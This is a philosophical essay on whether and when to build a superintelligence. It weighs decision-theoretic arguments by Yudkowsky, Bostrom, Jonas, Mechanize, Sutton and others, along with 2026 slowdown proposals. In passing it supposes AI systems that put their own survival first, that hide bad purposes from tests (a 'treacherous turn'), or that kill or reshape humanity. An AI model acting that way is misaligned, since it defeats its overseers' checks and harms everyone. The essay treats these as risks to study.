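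Other effects do not come in matching pairs. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to protect children from malaria. Saving a child's life may increase the population, though parents may have fewer children once they expect them to survive. Mogensen adds that a larger population may damage the environment but may also produce more inventions. Nobody knows how to weigh these considerations against one another. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, as opposed to the simple cluelessness of the old lady's case. Mogensen argues that because of complex cluelessness, even someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the malaria charity to one that once arranged for a sick boy to spend a day as Batman's assistant.

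A singularity is like the malaria nets example. People have reasons to expect good purposes, such as that AI systems learn moral concepts from human writing, and different reasons to expect bad ones, such as that competition may favour machines that put their own survival first. Nor can each possible effect of building a superintelligence be matched with an equally likely effect of not building one. A superintelligence might spend a million years on something no human can follow, for example, but that will happen only if somebody builds one.

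Training and competition make a machine more likely to end up with some purposes than others, even if people can't tell whether the likelier ones are good. We therefore can't assume a different symmetry, in which every unknown purpose worth +100 has an equally likely opposite worth −100.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. Greaves wonders whether the problem is less serious than it seems, because people face complex cluelessness whenever they choose a degree or decide whether to have children, and most of them manage. But a student considering law can ask lawyers what the work is like and switch to history if she dislikes it, whereas nobody can ask what life is like after a singularity, and the change may be irreversible.

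### Outcomes that change the person who values them

Even asking people who have had an experience may not tell you what it would be worth to you. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot work out in advance what having a first child would be worth to them, whatever other parents say. She introduces the problem by imagining that all your friends have become vampires. They say that it is wonderful, that they would never go back, and that you can't understand what it is like until you try it. You can't put a value on being a vampire because you have never had any experience like it. You may also dislike the thought of drinking blood now but love it afterwards, so it is unclear whether to go by your present or future preferences.

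The numerical example assumed that people know what the outcomes are worth and are unsure only about p. If Paul is right, they may not know what number should replace +100. Suppose people would now rate life under a superintelligence at −50, but would rate it at +80 after living that way for ten years. Perhaps they would have learned that this life was better than they expected. Or the superintelligence might have changed them until they approved of this life, in which case they would have rated it at +80 whatever the superintelligence's purposes were.

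Some of Paul's critics reply that people can rely on statistics. If most parents who resemble you are glad to have had children, you probably would be too. This works reasonably well for deciding whether to have children, but there are no such statistics for a singularity because none has happened before.

Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become, rather than whether they will enjoy it. Someone who is curious enough may accept the risk. But unlike a person who decides to have a child, those who build a superintelligence may be making the choice for everyone else.

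This argument does not apply to every outcome. Paul allows that you don't have to be eaten by a shark to know that it would be bad, and people likewise don't need to experience extinction to put a value on it. They know least about the value of outcomes in which they survive and change.

### Yudkowsky's argument for going ahead

In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later proposed coherent extrapolated volition, thought he could show that people should build a superintelligence even without knowing what life was for. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he held that humanity's role in the cosmos is to become its own successors or to create them. He also set out part of the argument formally that year in a message to a mailing list.

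Either some goal has real value or none does. Call the probability that some goal does q. If none does, every option is worth 0. An option A that would be worth V(A) in a world with a real purpose therefore has an expected value of

q × V(A) + (1 − q) × 0 = q × V(A).

The difference in expected value between A and another option B is q × [V(A) − V(B)]. As long as q is above zero, its size does not affect which option is better. Suppose that in a world with a real purpose, building a superintelligence would be worth 10 and not building one would be worth 4. The expected values are then 9 for building and 3.6 for not building if q is 0.9, and 0.1 and 0.04 if q is 0.01. So people can act as if life has a purpose, even if they strongly doubt it.

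Yudkowsky added that humans had failed to find this purpose, but that a superintelligence could find it and would then do what was right. When another member of the list objected that the purpose might be bad, Yudkowsky answered in December 1998 that it would still be good for a superintelligence to find this out and act on it. He also argued that people who feared the machine would wipe out humanity had no business objecting if that was the right thing to do, and no grounds for objecting if nothing was right.

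The algebra is correct, and people use the same reasoning all the time. A student deciding what to revise can ignore the chance that the school will cancel the exam, because the choice of topic would then make no difference. The problem is with the assumptions Yudkowsky put into the algebra.

He assumed that without an objective purpose every option scores zero, but people might still care whether they and their children live. Write H(A) for what an option is worth by those human concerns alone. The difference between the options is then

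q × [V(A) − V(B)] + (1 − q) × [H(A) − H(B)],

and q no longer drops out. Suppose building is better by 10 if there is a real purpose, but worse by 100 if there is not, because the machine kills everyone. If q is 0.1, building comes out 89 points worse. If q is 0.95, it comes out 4.5 points better.

In another message from that December, Yudkowsky dismissed such concerns as arbitrary because evolution had installed them for its own ends. If there were no real answers, he wrote, "then mine are as good as anyone's." By the same reasoning, a parent's wish for their children to survive would be as good an answer as his. Bostrom wrote to the same list in 1998 that people could also call the laws of physics arbitrary, but that this would not make them any less real.

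Bostrom also thought Yudkowsky exaggerated human ignorance. In his view, probably everyone on the list knew that it was wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun, and could name many similar truths. If one of those truths was that people now alive should get the chance to survive, they could not ignore it. For example, Bostrom was fairly sure that they should wait a year if doing so would greatly improve everyone's chances. Yudkowsky replied that perhaps he should have distinguished absolute from probable knowledge of morality. This concession helps Bostrom, because probable knowledge is enough to justify waiting.

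The argument also depends on the machine acting on whatever purpose it discovers. In an exchange from the same week, which Yudkowsky quotes in his reply, Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked, and wanted developers to give a superintelligence strong moral motives. Yudkowsky thought this would be disastrous. Developers who told a machine to value human survival would have to define "human", and if they did so carelessly, the machine might keep people alive for trillions of years, unable to change or die. He wanted the machine to look for the correct answers instead of following its makers' guesses.

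That is a good reason to be careful about built-in values, but it does not show that a machine without them would follow the correct ones. If p is the chance that it would find the real purpose and pursue it, and anything else would be a disaster, the expected value of building it is q × (200p − 100). As Yudkowsky said, doubt about whether life has a purpose does not affect the choice. But the remaining factor has the same sign as the expression at the start of this section, so his argument cannot help anyone who does not know p.

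Bostrom later asked whether Yudkowsky would be satisfied with a superintelligence that started out respecting human rights but was free to think about morality and eventually change its own motives. If there was an objective morality, the superintelligence should discover it anyway. If there was not, its respect for human rights might still protect people. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with this as an outcome of the debate, though he worried that a conflict between built-in and discovered goals might drive the machine insane.

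He had also claimed that a machine with no goals could reason its way to one. *Real meaning of life has been found*, a later forum post, defends the old argument and asks readers to explain what is wrong with it. A commenter asks why a machine with no goals would carry out the calculation.

Yudkowsky later rejected the argument completely. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a series of essays from 2008, he attributes it to his younger self, "Eliezer1997", and says he could not count its flaws. One was that he had thought of value as a kind of substance that a meaningless world lacked. Only differences in value between options affect a choice, so a world where every option is worth 100 drops out of the decision just as one where every option is worth 0 does. He had also assumed that any argument strong enough to move every possible mind must be about what humans mean by "right",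 and *That Tiny Note of Discord* identifies this as the flaw.

He decided his basic mistake had been looking for a clever way around something he did not understand. A blank spot on a map may hide a land mine, and a good excuse for not knowing about it will not protect anyone who steps there. He now thought nobody should build a superintelligence on a best guess. People sometimes have to act before they understand their situation, so they can't always follow this advice, but it suits a decision they can postpone and could never reverse.

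### Jonas and the forecast of doom

The philosopher Hans Jonas had already turned that caution into a rule. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that when a new technology puts humanity's existence at stake, people should give more weight to the forecast of doom than to the forecast of bliss. He thought people were entitled to gamble with what they owned, for example by putting their savings into a business. But nobody owns humanity's future, so nobody may gamble with it, however good the odds. Jonas made an exception for a leader who risks a nation's existence to save it from destruction, but not for one who does so to improve a tolerable life.

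In the numerical example, if the bad outcome meant the end of humanity, Jonas would stay put even if p were known to be 0.8. A follower of the worst-case rule would go ahead in that case, because the only expected value left would be +60.

People might reach Jonas's conclusion without a special rule by counting extinction as a much larger loss. If the bad outcome is worth −1,000, the expected value of going ahead is 1,100p − 1,000, which runs from −780 to −120 as p goes from 0.2 to 0.8, so staying put is better across the whole range. But someone who expects a superintelligence to fill the galaxy with happy lives could put the good outcome at +1,000 and leave the bad one at −100. Going ahead is then better for every p in that range, because its expected value is 1,100p − 100, which runs from +120 to +780. So people who disagree about the stakes may never need to argue about p. Jonas's rule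 blocks the second calculation because it does not let any gain, however large, make up for a risk to humanity's existence.

An obvious objection is that refusing also has unknown risks. A society that never built a superintelligence might die in a nuclear war or a pandemic that the machine would have prevented. If the chance of such a catastrophe is r, and it would also be worth −100, staying put has an expected value of −100r instead of 0. The worst expected value of going ahead was −60, so a follower of the worst-case rule would still refuse unless r could be higher than 0.6. Few people think the risk from other causes is that high. (The claim that refusing means certain death for everyone now alive would change the sum.)

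The objection is a more serious problem for Jonas's rule, because both options now come with a forecast of doom and the rule alone gives no way to choose which to heed. His exception might even favour building a superintelligence. If humanity would probably perish without one, building it would be an attempt to save humanity from destruction and not just to improve it. Supporters of the rule therefore have to show that the present state is tolerably safe, which requires the sort of estimate Jonas hoped to avoid.

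### What waiting is worth

Besides refusing for ever or going ahead now, people might wait and look for evidence. Suppose p is 0.5 and researchers develop a test that is right 70% of the time. Out of 100 possible superintelligences, 50 would be good and 50 bad, and the test would pass 35 of the good ones and 15 of the bad ones. If people built only those that passed, and otherwise stayed as they were, the average result would be (35 × 100 − 15 × 100) ÷ 100 = 20. Without the test, the choice was worth 0. A test that was right only 50% of the time would pass 25 of each and be worth nothing, and even a perfect test would be worth only 50.

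None of these figures include the losses from delay. If each year of delay loses 1 point, perhaps because it brings a 1% chance of some other catastrophe, then waiting 20 years for the 70% test would cancel out all of its value. Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that delay always makes things worse. He said that as technology advances, it takes fewer resources to destroy the world, and that nobody should choose to be less intelligent when so much is at stake. Bostrom thought that whether delay makes things worse depended on the circumstances, and that people should take as many precautions as they had time for.

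A test is also useful only if it could change somebody's decision. Someone who puts p at 0.8 expects 80 of the 100 superintelligences to be good, and the 70% test would fail 24 of those along with 14 bad ones. Since most of the failures would still be good, this person would go ahead whatever the result. Someone who puts p at 0.2 would refuse whatever the result. The test can therefore change the decisions only of people who put p between 0.3 and 0.7. Someone who follows the worst-case rule and has to allow for a p as low as 0.2 would not act on a test unless it was right at least 80% of the time. Mogensen mentions that people who follow this rule should, in some cases, even pay to avoid free information.

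The 70% figure also depends on the test catching bad machines as often as it recognises good ones, which Bostrom's treacherous turn makes doubtful. If 90% of the good machines and 90% of the bad ones passed, people would learn nothing from a pass.

Delay can also help by making a good outcome more likely. If a few more years of work raised p from 0.5 to 0.6, going ahead would be worth 20, as much as the 70% test. But developers can deliberately improve a machine's purposes only if they have some idea which purposes are better.

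How much people could gain from waiting depends on why they cannot judge the machine's purposes. If the machine is hiding them, better instruments could make a test much more accurate. Otherwise, people would have to improve their own understanding. Some philosophers want humanity to make time for this. *peterbarnett's shortform* quotes a passage that compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open, and to lost adventurers who climb to higher ground for a better view. The passage's author and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good life is.

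In the example, a long reflection corresponds to a very slow test of uncertain accuracy. If people debated for a century and came no closer to agreeing on how to weigh the number of lives against their quality, the delay would have left them no better able to judge a superintelligence's answer.

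## Are there really no alternatives?

People can spend a century debating what a good life is only if nobody builds a superintelligence in the meantime, but many of those who expect a singularity say there is no alternative to it. They may mean that nobody can prevent it, just as a man who has fallen out of an aeroplane cannot avoid hitting the ground. Or they may mean that people could prevent it but would be worse off if they did, as when a surgeon says there is no alternative to an operation that the patient could still refuse.

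Whether anyone can prevent a singularity depends on economics, politics and the nature of technology. Judging whether every alternative is worse requires some idea of how good the singularity would be, so anyone who thinks its value is unknowable is in a poor position to make that claim.

### A stream running into a valley

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make both claims about AI that could do every human job. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not keep from the valley floor. Their case for inevitability has three premises:

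1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so people discover technologies in roughly a fixed order, soon after they become possible.
2. People cannot give up a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.
3. AI that replaces human workers will offer such advantages, and will outcompete AI that only assists them.

They conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for somebody else to bring it about.

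To support the first premise, they point out that inventors often have the same idea at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Isolated societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, tax officials and professional armies.

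This is good evidence that some such technology will come, since people would still have had telephones if Bell had fallen ill. It is weaker evidence that the technology will come soon. Inventions may follow quickly once the ingredients exist, but people partly control how soon they exist. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. That power was available because companies had bought the chips.

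The evidence gives even less support to the idea that the technology must take a particular form. Barnett and colleagues mention that the Aztecs and the Spanish worshipped different gods. Both built great stone temples, but for different purposes. Even if somebody was bound to build a superintelligence, its purposes might likewise depend on who built it and how.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by someone who largely agrees that technology shapes societies, compares inevitable change to the break-up of the British Empire. Britain was too small to govern distant countries for ever, but Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Someone who knew in 1900 that India would become independent would still have had every reason to care how it happened.

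### Sutton's four steps

The computer scientist Richard Sutton won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In September 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in the podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable, for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
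2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Unlike Vinge, who relied on competition between governments and companies, Sutton does not assume that anyone is in a hurry. His argument is therefore about what will happen eventually, and it gives no date. He says the succession could turn out well or badly.

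Whether somebody eventually builds a superintelligence depends on how hard people try to prevent it. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that somebody builds one. The chance that nobody has done so is about 36% after 50 years and under 2% after 200. If people could reduce the yearly chance to 0.2%, the chance that nobody had done so after 200 years would be 67%. Sutton's conclusion that somebody will eventually build one holds if the yearly chance always stays well above zero, but reducing that chance could give people much longer to think about what to build.

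His first step is also weaker than it looks, because countries can agree on one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, though the prospect of substitutes made that easier. The fourth step fits the history of humans and chimpanzees better than the history of human politics, where the cleverest people have seldom been in charge. But the gap in intelligence between a superintelligence and people would presumably be wider than the gap between a clever minister and a king.

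Sutton encourages people to feel good about succession. From the universe's point of view, he says, it is a great transition from living things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to minds that can design other minds. It seems to him that people can choose whether to regard the machines as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. He also warns against feeling entitled to a good future just because humans were here first.

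Patel accepted all four steps but was not reassured. He pointed out that Nazis were human, and that nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of Nazis merely because they were family. He suggested giving AI systems good values, such as honesty, as parents do with children, even if nobody knows what true morality is. Sutton doubted that everyone could agree on any universal values, but he thought change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is hard to reconcile with his view that succession is inevitable, because people have little chance to volunteer for something that will happen whatever they say.

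### Wheels without carts

In *Technocalvinism* (2025), Luke Drago names the Mechanize view after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. He objects that people do not always use what they discover. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the things that separate civilisations invented, but the peoples of Mexico and Central America put wheels on children's toys and never used them for carts or pottery. A lack of roads does not explain this, since the Maya built a paved one more than 60 miles long. Some historians blame a lack of animals to pull carts, but Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows. Drago, like Mechanize, has a commercial interest in the dispute, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI models meant to serve individual users.

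The example shows that a society can neglect a useful technology for centuries, but not that it can do so safely. Mexico got its carts when the Spanish conquered it, which is what Barnett and colleagues would predict for a country that fell behind. Drago answers that no evidence could refute a claim about what everybody will use in the end if the claim has no time limit. He also accuses Mechanize of judging a technology's importance by what happened to it, so that anything people held back cannot count as decisive.

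That accusation is only partly fair. Barnett and colleagues say in advance that a technology is hard to resist if it has no good substitute and quickly brings large advantages. They would be wrong if every country gave up such a technology for a century.

Drago's better example is renewable energy. For a long time solar and wind power could not compete with coal. Governments and investors paid for them anyway because they could see the damage coal was doing, and renewable energy now competes with fossil fuels on price. Drago wants people to do the same with AI by investing in systems that help human workers and in narrow tools that are superhuman at one thing, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. This would be a real alternative if the tools were nearly as useful as a superintelligence. Otherwise somebody would still have a strong reason to build a superintelligence, just as many countries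 with solar panels still burn coal.

Confident forecasts about technology also have a poor record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). Sceptics have done no better. Theodore Modis, who thinks growth always levels off, calculated in 2005 that internet use would stop at around 72%. In the United States it has reached about 92% and is still rising. Adams may prove to have been only a few years early, but that would be luck, because coal production has little to do with whether machines can think.

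Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who is certain of a transformation has to be certain that machines can be intelligent, that past trends will hold over the long run, and that progress will keep accelerating. Against acceleration, they cite research suggesting that a given amount of research effort yields half as much progress every 13 years or so. Some of this scepticism is already out of date, because they were writing in January 2025, well before METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. That speed-up makes a singularity more likely and perhaps sooner, but not certain, and we can't tell from it whether people could stop one if they tried.

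### Technologies that people held back

Human cloning is the best-known technology that people could probably develop but have not. Barnett and colleagues accept it as a genuine exception but think it proves little. A cloned genius would take decades to grow up, so a country that allowed cloning would gain nothing from it for a generation, and cloning has been feasible for only about that long. A country with much better AI might gain an advantage within months. They dismiss the decline of nuclear power in the United States as a counterexample because people could burn coal or gas instead.

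Those who see no alternative cite the printing press, industrial machinery and encryption as examples of failed restraint. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers but could not stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of its machines, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. But in all these cases the authorities were trying to stop the spread of a technology that already existed. Stopping people from building something for the first time may be easier, especially if it takes an enormous data centre.

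Weapons are a closer comparison. Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons show that countries will not give up a decisive advantage. Several countries built them despite international efforts to stop them, but only nine have them today, partly because it is hard to hide the plants that enrich uranium. Most countries have also renounced biological weapons, although the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a huge secret programme. So countries can limit even very powerful weapons for decades, but some will cheat, and a single country that cheats may be enough to defeat limits on superintelligence if the first one built cannot be switched off.

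Data centres are easier to find than biological laboratories, but may not remain so. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that better algorithms let developers get the same results with about a sixth as much computing power each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 17,000 next year and fewer than 500 in three years. Inspectors who can find a data centre with 100,000 chips might miss one with 500. A lasting ban would therefore also have to slow research on algorithms, which is much harder to inspect.

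### How a forecast can help itself come true

Fisher and Severini think that if advanced AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to build a superintelligence. If both hold back, each gets 10, and if both build, each gets 2. A company that builds alone gets 6, and one that holds back while its rival builds gets 0. Let q be the chance that the rival will build. Holding back is then worth

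10 × (1 − q) = 10 − 10q,

and building is worth

6 × (1 − q) + 2q = 6 − 4q.

Holding back is better if q is below two thirds. So if each company expects the other to hold back, both hold back and get 10. If an essay or a rumour convinces each that the other will build, both build and get 2, although neither wanted this outcome.

In that example, the companies could escape by reassuring each other. Things are worse if the winner of the race would dominate the market, so that building alone is worth 12. Building is then worth 12 − 10q, which is 2 more than holding back, whatever q is. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by building regardless of what the other does, but both would be better off if neither built. Axios applied the term to the real AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Optimism would not help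 here, but a penalty for building might. With a penalty of 3, building would be worth 9 − 10q, and holding back would always be better by 1. The companies would have to expect to be caught, however, and belief in inevitability makes it less likely that anyone will set up inspections.

The belief can also affect who does the work. The Mechanize essay ends by asking whether readers want to "help accelerate the inevitable" and inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago calls this a recruiting tactic, and says that people who thought their cause was inevitable would not need to do anything for it. That doesn't follow, because people can reasonably want something inevitable to happen sooner. Still, an engineer who dislikes the work may take the job because they think somebody else would do it anyway. That may be true of one engineer, but if the few hundred best engineers all reason this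 way, they are the people each of them expects to do the work instead.

### What politicians and companies did in 2026

Belief in inevitability weakened somewhat in 2026, even among people who build AI. On July 28, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signatures according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Within a day it had more than 1,200, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary that endorses the request, stresses that the signatories were not asking anyone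 to slow down yet.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued that the risks depend on what builders and societies choose to do, and rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block dangerous training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of this wait, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

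Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). This suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic is one of the leading companies and small companies find it harder to pay for compliance. But a rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still reduce a real danger, as when a maker of safe cars lobbies for crash tests.

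In September, Sacks told the companies that they did not need Washington's permission to slow AI down, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. He thought they should be liable for harm their products cause instead of having to seek approval, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). His advice would work if the companies' only obstacle were a lack of confidence in one another, but not if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. A joint slowdown also has legal risks. The Associated Press reported in September, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, that subscribers were suing the companies, claiming that their leaders' support for slowing down broke competition law.

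Other critics want much more control than Amodei does. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about the race but thinks the industry should not police itself. He insists that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what companies find profitable. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development (*Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, Reason, November 2026). Sanders again called for a ban in a Senate speech in early December, but the bill has not become law. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*,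 Al Jazeera, November 2026).

All this makes it harder to believe that nobody with any influence would ever try to restrain AI. Several of the people best placed to win the race have asked for rules that would slow them down. So far these are mostly requests and proposals, and a company that expects no law to pass risks little by supporting one. Most of the proposals would only slow AI development. The Sanders bill aims to prevent a superintelligence altogether, but it would apply only in the United States and would need other countries to follow. Someone who believes in inevitability can still point out that no government has passed a law to prevent a superintelligence, though they have no example of a serious attempt that failed.

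### Would everything else be worse?

I. J. Good opened his 1965 paper by declaring that "the survival of man" depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He was writing during the Cold War, when a nuclear war might have ended civilisation first, and he thought every alternative was worse. In 1998, according to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He also thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, so there was no way to choose an alternative.

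In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) gives a more careful version of Good's original claim. He rejects the comparison between building a superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a person can stay safe by refusing to play, whereas people will still die if no one builds a superintelligence, as about 170,000 do every day. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

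He starts with a choice between building a superintelligence immediately and never building one. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would end ageing, so that everyone faced only the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. They would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when

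(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If a superintelligence could raise remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The acceptable risk also falls if people care less about the distant future. If they discount each future year by 3%, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years now and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 18/33, or about 45%. Bostrom emphasises that the simple model leaves out a great deal, and he goes on to add complications like these.

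The most important alternative is to wait. Suppose safety research reduces the risk by a tenth each year. If the risk is 50%, a year's delay raises the chance of surviving the launch from 50% to 55%. About 2.5% of people die of other causes in that year, but the delay is worthwhile because the gain is larger. If the risk is only 5%, a year's delay raises the chance of survival from 95% to 95.5%, which does not make up for those deaths. Bostrom calculates that, without discounting, the best delay is about nine years when the initial risk is 50%, eight months when it is 20%, and zero when it is 5%.

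Delay is often the best choice in his models, so they do not show that building a superintelligence now is the only option. He thinks the best time to delay would probably be after developers have a system they can study but before they release it fully, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to go fastest at that stage.

Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive when it ended. A temporary ban might become permanent, or the authorities might need so much power to enforce it that they became a danger themselves. He finds it less risky for a leading company to use up its head start on safety, but he says such a lead is currently only a few months. These risks are good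 reasons to design a pause carefully. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

There may also be alternatives that Bostrom's simplest model leaves out. Medical research, perhaps with the help of the narrow AI tools that Drago favours, might slow ageing without a superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would be a reason to wait longer. If people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it.

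### Whose lives count?

The most common objection is that Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. One reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* wrote that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent.

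Future people make an enormous difference to the sum. There are about 8 billion people alive, so their 40 remaining years come to 0.32 trillion years of life, and 1,400 years each would come to 11.2 trillion. Suppose that if humanity survives, people not yet born will live another 80 trillion years between them, which is what 8 billion people at a time would live in 10,000 years. Building a superintelligence then increases the total only if

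(1 − x) × (11.2 + 80) > 0.32 + 80,

so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 12%. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, it falls to little more than 0.1%. These figures assume that a superintelligence would not improve future people's lives or protect them from other disasters. If it would, people could accept a higher risk. An earlier calculation, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which Bostrom cites, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people would accept more.

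Bostrom replied that he does not think only existing people matter. He wanted to work out what follows from one part of a more complicated ethics, and he has written about future generations elsewhere. He also doubts that governments give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, since they often leave debts to the next generation. The reader who had brought up earlier generations answered that governments plan to keep nuclear waste buried for centuries, and that nearly any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if all living people would be happy until they died.

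Existing people also disagree with one another, because a delay would harm some of them much more than others. Bostrom observes that people who are old, ill or miserable have more reason to want an early launch than those who are young and comfortable. Patients normally decide whether to have surgery, but a few companies might make this decision for everyone. A woman of 85 who accepted a 50% risk for a chance of a cure would also be accepting it for her grandchildren, and she may well refuse for their sake.

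Finally, Bostrom assumes in his calculations that life after a successful launch would be worth living. He gives each year a positive weight for quality, and since there would be 35 times as many years, even quite poor ones could add up to more than people have now. But if a superintelligence kept people alive in a condition they hated, the extra 1,360 years would make things worse. To choose the weight, people have to assume something about what the superintelligence would do with them.

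## If there were no alternative, would judging it still have a point?

Bostrom wrote his calculations for people who can still decide whether and when to launch a superintelligence. Suppose instead that nobody can, and that the singularity will come whatever anyone does. Someone who accepts this might say there is no use in asking whether it will be good. Their reasoning, which we can call the mootness argument, would go like this:

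1. The point of judging a prospect good or bad is to help people choose whether to bring it about.
2. Nobody can choose whether the singularity comes about.
3. So there is no point in judging it.

We are granting the second premise, so the argument depends on the first, which fits a lot of ordinary life. A couple may spend weeks comparing two flats, but they usually stop once somebody else has rented one.

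### Accepting what nobody can change

The Stoic philosopher Epictetus gives the argument some of its best support. In *The Handbook*, he divides the world into things within our power, such as opinions and desires, and things beyond it, such as our bodies, property and reputation. When something beyond our power troubles us, he says, we should "be prepared to say that it is nothing to you." He thinks it foolish even to want one's wife and children to live for ever, and says people should wish events to happen as they do. On this advice, anyone fretting about an unavoidable singularity should stop and attend to their own conduct.

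Epictetus's view that nothing outside the will is good or bad may help a worrier, but it doesn't show that judgement exists only to guide choice, because he would say the same about a house fire that somebody could have prevented. He also tells people to ask what each event requires of them, such as fortitude for pain or patience for an insult, and they can't answer without first recognising what sort of event it is.

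The Stoics also had a reason to welcome whatever happened. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* explains, they believed that God had made the world as good as he could. They compared a person to a dog tied to a moving cart, which can follow willingly or be dragged. Following is more comfortable wherever the cart is going, but the dog has reason to be glad about the destination only if it can trust the driver. Nobody has a comparable reason to trust a singularity. Epictetus also assumed that our opinions and desires would stay in our power, but a superintelligence might be able to change them.

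The American philosopher William James offers a different kind of support in Lecture II of *Pragmatism* (1907), where he proposes settling philosophical disputes by asking what practical difference it would make to anyone if one side rather than the other were right. If it would make none, "all dispute is idle." A defender of the mootness argument could say that an unavoidable singularity will arrive on the same day and do the same things whether we call it good or bad.

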